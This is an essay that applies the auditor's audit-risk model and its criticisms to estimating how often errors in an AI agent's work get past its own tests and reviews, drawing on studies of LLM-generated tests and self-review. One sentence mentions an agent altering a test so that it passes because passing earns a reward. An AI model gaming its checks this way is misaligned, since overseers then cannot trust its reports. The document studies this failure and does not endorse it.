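In Waller's (1993) view, the problem begins before anyone assesses a probability, because the model is unclear about which events happen in which order. Prinsloo sets out Waller's corrected sequence, which starts with whether the controls prevented the error, a step that Graham's sequence omits. An error can occur only if the controls fail to prevent it, and they can detect it only after it occurs. The standards nevertheless combine prevention and detection in a single control risk.

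The difference matters when an auditor has to choose numbers. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 sets of accounts would contain a material error if the company had no controls. Preventive controls, such as locking the cash away, stop 100 of these errors. The other 200 occur, and controls such as a monthly reconciliation catch 140 of them. The true chance that an error occurs and gets past the controls is therefore 60 in 1,000, or 0.06.

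The auditor could put inherent risk at 0.30, by imagining the company without controls, or at 0.20, by counting the errors that actually occur. Control risk could be 60/300 = 0.20, if it covers prevention and detection, or 60/200 = 0.30, if it covers detection only. The four products are:

| | Control risk covers prevention and detection (0.20) | Control risk covers detection only (0.30) |
|---|---|---|
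| Inherent risk without any controls (0.30) | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Inherent risk with preventive controls in place (0.20) | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Two of the combinations are correct. Counting prevention twice makes the product a third too low, and leaving it out makes the product 50% too high. These mistakes can happen even if every check fails independently of the others.

Waller thought auditors were likely to mix the definitions. An auditor who asks how often the controls would catch an error that has occurred is thinking only about detection. An auditor who is supposed to imagine the company without controls usually knows something about them and cannot easily ignore that knowledge. Waller concluded that an auditor who follows the standards has no logical basis for treating the product of inherent and control risk as the chance that an error gets past the controls.

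He also argued that a subjective probability describes the assessor's knowledge of an event, so every risk assessment is conditional on what the auditor knows. Suppose an auditor learns that the chief accountant resigned mid-year. The auditor may raise the inherent risk, because the replacement will make more mistakes, and the control risk, because nobody was reviewing entries in the meantime. Both assessments then rise because of the same fact.

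Waller could not predict whether this dependence would be positive or negative in practice. He thought it would probably be positive if auditors gave more weight to general facts, such as management's operating style, than to specific ones. Specific facts include how easily someone could steal an asset, which bears on inherent risk, and whether different people handle and record the asset, which bears on control risk.

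Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, also said the dependence arises because the model leaves out the preventive side of control risk. They thought auditors knew about the problem and adjusted their judgments for it.

### Kinney on what follows an alarm

The formula multiplies the probability that an error occurs by the probabilities that each check misses it, so it counts only this one way for an audit to fail. Kinney criticized this in *Achieved Audit Risk and the Audit Outcome Space* (1989). As Prinsloo explains his argument, the formula gives the true audit risk only if the accounts end up correct whenever a check signals an error. But an auditor who finds signs of an error may do more work, decide that the first result was a fluke, and approve accounts that are wrong.

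Kinney had already warned in 1983 about auditors who revise their plans in response to what they find. Kinney wrote that auditing "until you 'feel good'" about a client's balances may not be enough. In the running example, the reviewer's test misses 25 percent of the 60 errors that get past the first check. Suppose that whenever the test indicates an error, the reviewer runs another test that also misses 25 percent, and accepts the work if the second test finds nothing. Even if the two tests are independent, the chance of accepting an error is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.44. About 26 errors get through instead of 15, although the reviewer has done more work.

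Kinney objected that the result of an earlier check affects whether a later one takes place and how much weight it gets. Cushing and Loebbecke were concerned instead that two checks might miss the same error for the same reason. Both objections mean that an auditor cannot simply multiply the miss rates of the checks in the plan.

Aldersley (1989) replied that some of Kinney's extra paths do not matter in practice. He did not think the AICPA should change its standards, because a knowledgeable reader would see that the formula does not fit such cases and would not simply turn the words of SAS 47 into algebra and solve it. But he accepted the main point about revised plans, that if the decision to do more work depends on earlier results and the auditor leaves this out of the calculation, the audit risk achieved "will almost certainly be understated". Kinney and Aldersley disagreed mainly about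 whether auditors would notice the problem without a warning in the standards.

Standard-setters defend the formula by calling it a planning aid. On Cushing and Loebbecke's test, that defense succeeds only if auditors know when to stop trusting the product. Leslie and two coauthors had defended the formula similarly, as an oversimplified but easily understood starting point. Waller doubted this defense. He accepted that the model might not deserve to be treated as logically exact, but he thought that policy on audit risk should have a rigorous foundation such as probability theory.

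### Setting a risk at its maximum

Auditors who worry about dependence can set inherent risk at 1, as SAS 39 did and SAS 47 allowed. This raises the calculated audit risk, so the auditor has to do more testing. Cushing and Loebbecke similarly thought that conservative estimates of inherent risk, control risk and analytical review risk could "go a long way" toward avoiding an underestimate.

But setting inherent risk at 1 does not remove the dependence among the other factors. Two of Cushing and Loebbecke's three examples, the links from controls to analytical procedures and from controls to detailed tests, do not involve inherent risk. Both links were present in the SAS 39 formula, which already had inherent risk at 1.

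In one case from the PCAOB's table, the controls miss 50 percent of errors, the analytical procedures miss 30 percent, and the detailed test can miss up to 33 percent and still meet a 5 percent target for audit risk. If the analytical procedures instead miss 60 percent of the errors that the controls have missed, because both rely on the same unreliable records, and inherent risk is still 1, audit risk is 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.33, or 10 percent.

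The auditor may still be safe, because the true inherent risk is usually below 1. If it is 0.40, the true audit risk is 4 percent, which is within the target. If it is 0.75, the true audit risk rises to 7.5 percent. Setting inherent risk at 1 gives a safety margin equal to 1 divided by the true inherent risk. This margin is largest for the safest clients and disappears as inherent risk approaches 1, when the auditor needs it most.

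In the running example, the margin is 1/0.30, or about 3.3, and with it the formula gives an audit risk of 1 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. That margin is enough when the agent's checks and the reviewer have an error correlation of 0.4, because the true audit risk is then 0.036. It is not enough in the example with easy and hard tasks, where the true audit risk is 0.072.

Setting control risk at 1 works better against dependence between the controls and the auditor, because audit risk cannot exceed inherent risk times the auditor's own miss rate, however closely the controls' misses and the auditor's are linked. In the running example, this limit is 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075. The limit holds only if the auditor's miss rate is based on this client's own errors. If the auditor uses several tests, the tests' misses may still be correlated.

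Both settings require unnecessary work when the checks are independent. To reach an audit risk of 0.015 in the running example, a reviewer who sets inherent risk at 1 may miss only 7.5 percent of errors, rather than 25 percent. If control risk is set at 1 instead, the limit is 5 percent. Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler thought that auditors need not automatically do this extra work, because their research suggested that auditors already consider earlier assessments when making later ones.

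### How auditors assess the risks

Waller used data from real audits by KPMG Peat Marwick, which required its auditors to record an inherent risk and a control risk for each assertion in every significant account. According to Prinsloo, Waller's sample contained about 5,000 assessments from 215 audits and covered inventory, money owed by customers and money owed to suppliers. Waller expected the two risks to be associated but found no significant association.

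This result is weak evidence for independence, because the auditors had set control risk at the maximum in most cases, probably to save effort, and a number that hardly varies cannot show much association with another. Morton and Felix (1990), in *Assessing Control Risk*, explain that an auditor may set the maximum because they believe the controls have serious weaknesses, or because they believe the controls are strong but have decided that testing them would cost more than it saved. The standard then in force allowed the maximum in both cases, so the recorded control risk was not necessarily what the auditor believed.

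The sample was also less informative than its size suggests. Auditors typically gave every assertion in an account the same inherent and control risk, so the assessments within an account were mostly duplicates. Leslie's examples of securities and concrete supports illustrate the problem with this practice. The dependence could also be positive at some clients and negative at others, so the two could partly cancel out across the 215 audits.

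Messier and Austen avoided the problem of unvarying control risk by running an experiment. They gave 124 senior auditors and managers eight cases that varied in four inherent risk factors and in the results of control tests. Some of the factors were pervasive, affecting the whole company, and others were specific to one part of its accounts. Both kinds significantly affected the auditors' assessments of inherent risk and control risk, and the two assessments were positively correlated. Because the auditors already had the results of control tests, they had no reason to save effort by setting control risk at the maximum. This may be why the experiment found an association and Waller's field data did not.

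Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler tested whether auditors let one assessment influence the next. They had experienced auditors assess the risks in a series of cases. Prinsloo reports that the researchers could predict each assessment substantially better from the facts of the case and the auditor's earlier assessments than from the facts alone. Auditors who had judged inherent risk to be higher assessed control risk differently, even when the control test results were the same.

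The two teams published their papers in the same issue of a journal, and the Journal of Accountancy swapped the papers' titles when it summarized them. Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler wrote *The Audit Risk Model: An Empirical Test for Conditional Dependencies Among Assessed Component Risks*, and Messier and Austen wrote the paper on pervasive and specific risk factors.

The chain rule requires conditional assessments. Prinsloo nevertheless treats both results as evidence against the formula, because dependent assessments contradict its assumption of independence. If the auditor of the riskier firm in the earlier example raises control risk from 0.20 to 0.40 because of what the inherent risk assessment revealed, the two assessments become correlated and the product becomes correct. Auditors who give both firms 0.20 make the formula unreliable, even though the two risks could look independent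 in their files.

Neither experiment shows that auditors adjust by the right amount. An auditor who raised the riskier firm's control risk from 0.20 to 0.25 would count as adjusting in the right direction, but would still expect 75 errors in 1,000 to get past the controls when the true number is 120. The results could also reflect habit, since someone who has just judged one risk to be high may judge the next to be high without considering how the controls would handle the errors. The cases were hypothetical, so there were no true risks to compare the answers with.

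Surveys and interviews show how much the evidence for inherent risk and control risk overlaps. Haskins and Dirsmith (1995) took 48 features of a client's control environment from interviews and audit manuals, and asked audit teams how relevant each was to each risk. In the 146 usable questionnaires, the two ratings did not differ significantly for 37 features. Nine were rated more relevant to control risk and two to inherent risk. The list contained only features of the control environment, so the overlap might be smaller for other facts about a company, such as how complicated its products are. Shailer, Wade and colleagues (1998) found a similar blurring of the two risks among senior auditors at large firms in Sydney, Kuala Lumpur and Auckland.

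### Whether the product misled auditors

Even a large error in the product of the risks does little damage if auditors ignore the result, and some evidence suggests that they did. Prinsloo describes a study by Daniel (1988), who asked 33 audit managers to assess the risks in an actual client's receivables. The formula gave an audit risk of about 1 percent, while the managers put it at about 5 percent. They may have been allowing for dependence, but Daniel thought it more likely that 5 percent was the risk they wanted, the most their firms would accept, or a figure they knew from examples in the literature.

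In Buckless's experiments, audit managers combined the risks in a way closer to addition than multiplication, and achieved a lower audit risk than the formula implies. Auditors interviewed by Haskins and Dirsmith were cautious in a different way, doing more work when the control environment was bad but hesitating to do less when it was good. This habit wastes effort on well-run clients, but it limits the harm when an auditor's opinion of the controls is too favorable.

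Mock and Wright (1999) examined the working papers of 74 manufacturing clients. They found that a few individual risks were associated with the audit plans, but the assessed inherent and control risks were not associated with changes in the plans. If this was typical, an understated product would seldom have led to a smaller audit. It would also mean that auditors were not using the model for planning, which its defenders claimed was its purpose.

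### Evidence from errors that auditors found

Most of these studies measured assessed risks, which are opinions. Two also had information about actual errors.

Kreutzfeldt and Wallace (1990) studied 260 audits by Arthur Andersen and compared 75 measures of the clients' controls with the errors the auditors found. According to Prinsloo, more than half of the measures of the control environment were significantly related to how often errors occurred, and the link was strong for about 70 percent of the measures of accounting controls. This supports Cushing and Loebbecke's claim that errors and controls are connected. But Kreutzfeldt and Wallace acknowledged that some of their control measures might be proxies for inherent risk. Bédard, who commented on the study, added that auditors may have found fewer errors at clients with strong controls because they tested less there.

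Waller's data also included whether the auditors had found an error larger than they were willing to tolerate. Auditors found such errors more often where they had assessed inherent risk as higher. This association was weak across all assertions but considerably stronger for the most important assertion in each account. This suggests that auditors thought carefully about that assertion and filled in the others mechanically. If so, a formula that used their numbers would have had at most one carefully considered estimate of inherent risk per account.

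Both sets of data contain only errors that somebody detected. An error that got past both the controls and the auditor was not recorded in the working papers, so an audit in which every check had failed looked the same as an audit of correct accounts. Neither study could therefore measure the joint miss rate, which is the share of errors that get past every check.

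## Formulas proposed in place of the simple product

An auditor who has finished checking and found no errors wants to know how likely the accounts are to be wrong. The product of the three risks is a share of all accounts, including those that failed a check, so it does not give this probability. In 1980 a study group of the Canadian Institute of Chartered Accountants (CICA) recommended a formula for calculating it.

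### The chance of an error after a clean result

In the running example the answer is 0.021, because 15 of the 715 pieces that pass every check are wrong. In general, the flawed work that passes is a share AR of everything produced, and the sound work is a share 1 − IR, so:

posterior risk = AR / (AR + 1 − IR)

"Posterior" means after seeing the evidence. Woodhead (1992), in *Audit Risk Modelling*, contrasts this Canadian approach with the multiplicative one familiar in the United States and Britain. Leslie, who published the formula with two coauthors in 1979, thought only this kind of model was appropriate for judging a finished audit.

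He compared the two formulas for an audit in which the controls miss 30 percent of errors, analytical procedures miss 40 percent and the detailed test misses 25 percent. These are some of his results:

| Inherent risk | Product | Posterior risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0015 | 0.0016 |
| 0.25 | 0.0075 | 0.0099 |
| 0.50 | 0.0150 | 0.0291 |
| 0.75 | 0.0225 | 0.0826 |
| 0.95 | 0.0285 | 0.3631 |
| 1.00 | 0.0300 | 1.0000 |

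At an inherent risk of 0.75, the posterior is 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.25), or 0.0826, nearly four times the product. The checks are as effective as in the other rows, but only a quarter of the accounts were sound to begin with, so accounts with undetected errors make up a larger share of those that pass.

The bottom row shows a problem for auditors who set inherent risk at 1 to be safe. In the posterior formula, a value of 1 means that a material error is certain to exist, and no clean result can lower that probability. Using the formula therefore requires an actual estimate of inherent risk.

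This formula can also require much more testing than the product. To bring the posterior down to 0.03 when inherent risk is 0.75, the detailed test can miss only 8.6 percent of errors, whereas the product would allow 33 percent, so the sample has to be about 2.2 times as large. Leslie wanted the AICPA to replace its formula with this one, but the PCAOB's sampling standard still uses the product.

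Kinney doubted that the high-risk cases would arise often in this form. An auditor who expects a material error would probably estimate its size and have the accounts adjusted, or ask the client to correct them, instead of running a test designed to confirm that nothing is wrong. Leslie similarly suggested that an auditor who expects an error and fails to find it should search further, whereas most auditors started with a small sample and enlarged it only if they found errors.

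### The dispute over the Canadian model

Cushing and Loebbecke called the simple product, with inherent risk included, "equivalent to the CICA model". Leslie complained that they had not read far enough. The product appeared in the CICA study, but the study group explained on the same page that it did not recommend the formula.

The mistake only slightly weakens their argument about dependence, because the recommended formula contains the same product. Leslie answered that argument separately, by proposing that the auditor assess inherent risk and the preventive controls together, as the prior probability of an error, and treat only the controls that detect errors as a separate check.

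This deals with the effect of good controls on how many errors arise, without counting prevention twice. It doesn't help with Cushing and Loebbecke's other two examples, which concern the auditor's own procedures.

### The posterior when checks are correlated

The posterior formula is correct if the audit risk in it is correct. An auditor who gets that figure by multiplying separately measured miss rates carries the same error into the posterior. For the running example and the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, the results are:

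| | Independent checks | Error correlation of 0.4 | Easy and hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit risk | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.072 |
| Posterior risk | 0.021 | 0.049 | 0.093 |

The effect of correlation is easiest to see in odds. Before any check, the odds of an error are 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. If sound work always passes, a clean result from both checks multiplies these odds by the joint miss rate. For independent checks that rate is 0.05, which cuts the odds to a twentieth of their initial value. At a correlation of 0.4 the rate is 0.119, which cuts them only to about an eighth. Statisticians call this multiplier a Bayes factor, and *Bayesian Approach to Audit Evidence* recommends it to auditors as a measure of the strength of their evidence.

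The average posterior can also hide large differences between tasks. Among tasks that pass both checks, about 0.3 percent of the easy ones contain a material error, compared with about 78 percent of the hard ones (roughly 70 of 90). A reviewer who can tell easy tasks from hard ones should calculate a posterior for each kind.

### False alarms and corrected errors

The Canadian formula assumes that sound work always passes. Kinney pointed out that checks sometimes reject sound accounts, which leaves fewer of them among those that pass. If f is the share of sound work that the checks wrongly reject, the formula becomes:

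posterior risk = AR / (AR + (1 − IR)(1 − f))

In the case with an inherent risk of 0.25, Kinney assumed that analytical procedures raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time and the detailed test 10 percent, which increased the posterior probability of misstatement from 0.0099 to 0.0116. Johnstone likewise concluded that auditors need both the miss rate and the false alarm rate to turn a test result into a probability that the accounts are right.

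Kinney also noticed that Leslie's tree leaves out errors that the controls catch. In practice the company corrects these errors, and the corrected accounts go on to the auditor with the others. Adding them to the sound accounts lowers the posterior from 0.0099 to 0.0080. When inherent risk is 0.75, the drop is much larger, from 0.083 to 0.028, which is not far above the product.

Both figures can be right, depending on what the auditor knows. Leslie assumed that the auditor would look into what the controls had found. The figure is 0.083 if the auditor learns that they found no material error, and 0.028 if the auditor knows only that the company corrected whatever it caught. An AI agent normally fixes the errors that its tests catch, so in the running example 940 sound pieces and 15 flawed ones would pass, giving a posterior of 0.016. For a draft that passed the agent's tests without any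 corrections, the posterior would still be 0.021.

Conditioning on the evidence also helps when an auditor keeps testing until a result looks good. In Leslie's example, an auditor finds one failure in a sample of 60 items, then tests 35 more and finds no others. A Bayesian auditor would reach the same conclusion as one who planned a sample of 95 and found one failure, because the failure remains part of the evidence.

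In the running example, suppose the reviewer's test has a false alarm rate of 10 percent and repeated tests on the same piece are independent. After one clean test, the posterior probability of a flaw is 15/645, or 0.023. If the test instead raises an alarm and a repeat comes back clean, about 11 flawed pieces and 63 sound ones would give those results, so the posterior is 0.15. A reviewer who reported only the clean repeat would understate the probability of a flaw by a factor of more than six.

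### Errors just below the material size

Both formulas treat the accounts as either free of error or wrong by exactly the smallest material amount. Leslie considered this a serious weakness of his own model. Real accounts often contain errors slightly too small to be material. Such accounts are acceptable, but few of them give an error-free sample, so an error-free sample distinguishes acceptable accounts from unacceptable ones less well than the formulas imply.

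He kept the inherent risk at 0.75 but spread the possible errors over a range, with the most likely sizes near the material amount. The posterior rose from 0.083 to 0.246. With an inherent risk of 0.25, the same change raised it from 0.0099 to 0.043, or to only 0.017 if the most likely errors were half the material size. The result depends heavily on a distribution that the auditor has to choose by judgment. Kinney was not convinced that a continuous range would change sample sizes much, and thought the imprecision of the auditor's estimates might matter more.

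### Belief functions and ignorance

An inherent risk of 0.50 can mean that half of all similar accounts contain a material error, or that the auditor has no evidence either way. *AUDITOR'S ASSISTANT* (Shafer, Shenoy and Srivastava, 1988) describes audit software based on belief functions, which distinguish these cases by dividing a total of 1 into support for a claim, support against it, and a part that the evidence doesn't assign to either.

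In their example, auditors find a client's accounting staff competent and trustworthy, and judge that this gives 0.60 support to the claim that receivables are fairly stated. The other 0.40 is uncommitted, because nothing suggests the receivables are misstated. The plausibility of a misstatement is 1 minus the support for the claim, or 0.40 here. Shafer and colleagues interpret this plausibility as the maximum risk. Before the auditors have any evidence, the support on both sides is 0 and the plausibility of a misstatement is 1.

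On this reading, setting inherent risk at 1 makes sense because it means the auditor does not yet have evidence against an error. Srivastava and Shafer used this idea in 1992 to derive formulas for audit risk. According to Srivastava and Mock's *Audit Risk Formula with Mixed Evidence*, Srivastava and Shafer showed that the AICPA's product can be read as a product of plausibilities. They also gave formulas for combining evidence about single claims, whole accounts and the complete financial statements, a task the AICPA model leaves to the auditor's judgment.

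For a single claim, Dempster's rule, the theory's standard way of combining evidence, multiplies in the same way as the simple product. Suppose tracing a sample of receivables gives 0.80 support to the claim that they are genuine, and letters from customers give 0.90. The uncommitted parts are 0.20 and 0.10. The rule multiplies them to get 0.02, so the combined support is 0.98. In the running example, it would multiply 0.30, 0.20 and 0.25 and leave a plausibility of 0.015.

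Dempster's rule also requires independent evidence. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, explains the general idea as never counting an item of evidence twice, which rules out treating experts with overlapping experience as independent sources. If an auditor enters the same 0.60 judgment twice, the support rises to 0.84 even though there is no new evidence. Similarly, the 0.015 in the running example is a maximum only if the checks are independent. At an error correlation of 0.4, the true audit risk is 0.036, more than twice that figure.

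Denœux proposes a "cautious rule" for reliable sources that may overlap in unknown ways. When two items support the same claim, the rule keeps only the stronger, so 0.80 and 0.90 give 0.90, and the same 0.60 entered twice remains 0.60. Applied to the agent's checks and the reviewer, the rule leaves 0.20 uncommitted instead of 0.05. That 0.20 equals the upper limit on their joint miss rate, and multiplying it by the inherent risk gives an audit risk of 0.06. The rule avoids understating the risk when the two checks overlap, but it gives no credit for a second check that is independent.

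### One piece of evidence for several claims

Wrongly assuming independence can also make the evidence look too weak. Srivastava (1995), in *The Belief-Function Approach to Aggregating Audit Evidence*, considers letters from customers that give 0.90 support to each of two claims, that the receivables exist and that their value is right. The account is fairly stated only if both claims are true. Treating the two judgments as independent gives 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81. But both come from the same letters, and Srivastava argues that the support for both claims together is 0.90. An auditor who used 0.81 might do more testing than the target requires.

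To take account of such links, the auditor draws a network that connects each piece of evidence to every claim it bears on, and software combines the results. The network contains only the links the auditor knows about, so if two procedures rely on the same faulty customer list and nobody has noticed, the software will treat them as separate evidence. Links were also hard to draw in early versions because the 1988 software could handle only networks without loops. For simplicity, Shafer and colleagues treated the letters' support for two claims as independent in their example.

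The 1992 formulas assumed that all the evidence was favorable, which suits planning an audit better than judging its results. Srivastava and Mock extended them to mixed evidence. In an example from Shafer and colleagues, a comparison of figures gives 0.80 support to the client's allowance for bad debts, and a major customer's bankruptcy filing gives 0.10 support against it. Dempster's rule discards the 0.08 of conflicting support and rescales the rest. The result is 0.78 support for the allowance, 0.02 against it and 0.20 uncommitted. The filing therefore raises the plausibility of a misstatement from 0.20 to 0.22.

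Belief functions are most useful when the auditor has no measured error rates, which happens less often with an AI agent than with a company.

### Inherent and control risk as one figure

A simpler change is to assess inherent and control risk jointly. Kinney argued for this while the AICPA's board was drafting SAS 47, and the standard allowed it as an option. In the running example, the combined figure is 0.06, the share of work that reaches the reviewer with a material error.

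A direct count of this share reflects any link between making errors and missing them. In the example with easy and hard tasks, a count gives the true figure of 0.12, twice the product of the two averages. Counting also avoids Waller's problem of where prevention belongs. The reviewer's miss rate must still be conditional, because using the average miss rate of 0.25 would give an audit risk of 0.03, less than half the true 0.072.

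The combined figure is also enough to calculate a posterior if the producer corrects every error it catches, because the work that reaches the reviewer is then sound except where the producer missed an error. If the producer instead discards work in which it catches an error, the calculation also needs inherent risk.

The combined figure doesn't show where the risk comes from. A figure of 0.06 could come from an agent that makes errors in 30 percent of its drafts and misses 20 percent of those errors, or from one that makes errors in 10 percent and misses 60 percent. Better tests could help the second agent far more, because it misses most of its errors. Without the tests, the share of flawed drafts reaching the reviewer would rise to 30 percent for the first agent but only 10 percent for the second.

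## How an agent's mistakes carry over into its own tests and reviews

An agent's control risk depends largely on whether the cause of an error also affects the agent's tests and reviews. This can happen in five main ways. The agent may misread the task and base its tests on the same misreading, write tests that expect the faulty code's behavior, lack the knowledge to recognize the error, check its work against the same faulty data that caused the error, or alter a test to make it pass because passing earns a reward.

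Auditors could not measure such links well, because an error that nobody detected left no record. Software researchers can measure them by running an agent's tests on programs they already know to be wrong. Several have also tried to reduce the links by having the model start a new session without the history of the old one. This stops faulty code from shaping the tests, but only if the new session doesn't see the code, and it does much less about the other causes.

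### Testing for a misreading

Suppose a company whose financial year starts in April asks an agent to forecast its cash "for next year". The agent takes this to mean January to December. It builds twelve monthly columns and writes a test checking that the first is January and the last is December. The test passes, but it would have failed on the April-to-March forecast the company wanted.

A fresh session has to interpret the same request. If the model misreads it as meaning the calendar year in nine sessions out of ten, a fresh session will probably repeat the mistake. If it does so in only one out of ten, a fresh session will usually read the request correctly and write a test that exposes the error. A fresh session therefore helps mainly with misreadings that vary between sessions.

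Only the company can settle which year it meant. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), a study of automatic test generation, similarly concludes that writing a correct specification still needs a human. It also warns that people easily mistake passing tests for proof that the code is correct.

### Faulty code as the source of its own tests

A unit test runs a small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected result. The line that states the expected result is called an assertion. A model that can see the program may work out the expected result from the code, so the test asserts whatever the code does, even if the code is wrong.

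*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives an example from a widely used Java library. One method compares two pieces of text and should treat "abc" as equal to "abc" even if they are stored as different types of object. A model that saw a faulty version, which treated them as unequal, wrote a test asserting that they were unequal. When the researchers gave the model its own short description of what the method was meant to do instead of the code, it wrote a test asserting that they were equal, which exposed the bug.

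The researchers repeated this comparison on 318 methods with real bugs, using 11 models. Each model wrote one set of tests from the faulty code and another from the corrected code. On average, 3.84 percent of the tests written from faulty code asserted the faulty behavior, compared with 0.46 percent of those written from corrected code. The share of tests that exposed the bug was 2.98 percent with the faulty code and 8.51 percent with the corrected code. This difference in bug detection overstates what a user could gain, because the corrected code already contains the right behavior.

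More capable models were no less likely to repeat the code's mistakes in their tests. Models using extended reasoning asserted the faulty behavior in 4.61 percent of their tests, against 2.94 percent for the others. The models that found the most bugs when working from corrected code also tended to be misled most by faulty code, with a correlation of 0.72 between the two shares. One possible reason is that models that follow code closely also copy its mistakes.

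Counting methods instead of tests gives a figure closer to control risk. When shown the faulty code, the average model exposed the bug in about 45 of the 318 methods, or 14 percent. That rose to 55 when the researchers removed the method's code and left only its surroundings, such as its name and the rest of the class, and to 73, or 23 percent, when they replaced the code with the model's own description. The models found more bugs when they could not see the code containing them. These bugs came from open-source projects, so the effect doesn't depend on the model having made the mistake itself.

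### Tests written before and after seeing the code

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) ran the experiment on faulty programs that models had written. They used five models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The tasks came from three public benchmarks, which are collections of programming problems with correct solutions and tests. HumanEval+ has 164 Python problems, MBPP has 974 introductory ones, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 harder ones that often require outside software libraries.

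The researchers selected the faulty programs in four steps:

1. Each model wrote ten solutions to every task, at a setting that encouraged variety.
2. The researchers ran the solutions against the benchmark's tests and kept those that ran without crashing but gave at least one wrong output.
3. They dropped any program that failed more than half of the tests, because its fault was too easy to find.
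4. If several faulty programs remained for a task, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests.

They then compared two ways of writing tests. In the first, the conversation contained the task, the faulty program as the model's answer, and a request for tests. In the second, a fresh session wrote tests from the task description alone. In both cases the model could repair tests that didn't compile, but it could not adjust them to make the program pass. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one.

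Tests written from the description alone detected about 25 percent of the faults, compared with about 14 percent for tests written after the faulty code in the same conversation. The difference was statistically significant for all five models.

The researchers also had fresh sessions write tests after seeing the code. The table shows how many percentage points lower each model's detection rate was than when it wrote tests from the description alone. The two middle columns cover prompts meant to improve the tests. Chain-of-thought asks the model to reason through the expected behavior first, and chain-of-verification asks it to question and correct its first set of tests.

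| Model | Fresh session with description and code | Chain-of-thought with code | Chain-of-verification with code | Same session as the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |

A fresh session that sees the code loses about as much as the original session (first and last columns), so most of the harm comes from seeing the code rather than the rest of the conversation. Neither reasoning prompt closed the gap. Losses were slightly larger, at 11.4 to 20.7 points, when the model was asked to summarize the code before testing it.

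Models given both the task description and the code detected only 1.9 points more than models given the code alone, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model.

Neither the number of tests nor their coverage, the share of the program's lines that they run, explains the result. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with chain-of-verification and 4,374 from the description alone, but detected fewer faults with chain-of-verification. Coverage averaged between 95 and 99 percent for every model in both main workflows. A user who saw many passing tests and 97 percent coverage would have learned little about whether the program was correct.

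Tests written from the description detected more faults than tests written with the code in view, even though they often triggered the faulty behavior less frequently. The most likely explanation is that the tests written with the code in view reached the fault, but their assertions specified the wrong output. Konstantinou and his coauthors did not check the assertions directly, so this is an inference.

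They also repeated the MBPP tasks with vaguer or less complete descriptions, which Akli and colleagues had written for an earlier study. Tests written from these descriptions alone still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written from the original descriptions and the faulty code. On these simple tasks, seeing faulty code reduced fault detection more than vague or incomplete descriptions did.

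### From detection rates to control risk

A detection rate of 14 percent means a control risk of 0.86, and 25 percent means 0.75. For the 300 flawed drafts in the running example, this would give:

| | Tests written after the code | Tests written from the description |
|---|---|---|
| Control risk | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Errors the tests catch | 42 | 75 |
| Errors that reach the reviewer | 258 | 225 |
| Permitted detection risk for an audit risk of 0.015 | 0.058 | 0.067 |

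The fresh session catches nearly twice as many errors but reduces the number that reach the reviewer by only 13 percent.

Neither control risk is a good estimate for ordinary work, because the researchers chose faults that were hard to find. An agent's tests should miss fewer typical errors. The programs were also small. In a large project, a description may leave out much of what the code has to do, so tests written without seeing the code could do worse. The gap of 0.11 might therefore be larger or smaller elsewhere.

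The gap also measures only the effect of seeing the code. The same model wrote the tests in both workflows, so any weakness from its training was present in both. That weakness and the difficulty of the faults both contribute to the 0.75, and this experiment cannot separate them.

Hiding the code can lead to more false alarms. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (Alves, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) counted errors in tests that three models wrote from either correct code or a description of it. GPT-4o made fewer errors when it worked from descriptions, but Amazon Q made more. When a test wrongly fails, an agent may change correct code to make the test pass.

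### Models reviewing their own output

Agents also reread their work. Any reviewer has to read the work, so the question is whether a model reviews it differently when it sees the work as its own.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by planting the same error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, which the model then continued. The test covered trivial questions, school mathematics and harder problems, with 14 openly available models that did not use extended reasoning.

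Tsui defined the blind spot as 1 minus the ratio of the two success rates. If a model reaches the right answer in 80 percent of cases when the error is the user's and in 28 percent when it is the model's own, the blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65 percent. The average across the 14 models was 64.5 percent. These models were able to correct the errors but usually didn't when the errors were in their own answers.

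Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average, and further training on 5,306 examples of corrected mistakes cut it by 76 percent. Tsui traced the blind spot to training data, because words that introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However", are rare in ordinary training examples but common in examples from reasoning models. Newer models that reason at length may therefore have a smaller blind spot. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) lists repeated self-feedback and reinforcement learning among the methods that improve self-correction, though it also cites work in which self-refinement made the output worse.

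In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) compared self-review with review in a fresh session. He planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, from Python functions to presentation scripts, and had the same model review them under four conditions.

| Reviewer's information | Planted errors found | Comments that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Full history of the original session | 28.3% | 26.2% |
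| Full history and a first review | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Fresh session with the work and the original prompt | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Fresh session with the work alone | 27.1% | 31.5% |

A single self-review found about as many errors as a fresh session that saw only the work. The fresh session scored slightly higher on a measure that combines the two columns (28.6 against 27.1), but the difference was not statistically significant. Song's first version reported a clear advantage for the fresh session. He withdrew that claim after finding that it came from the first of three runs and that he could not verify the records of one self-review run.

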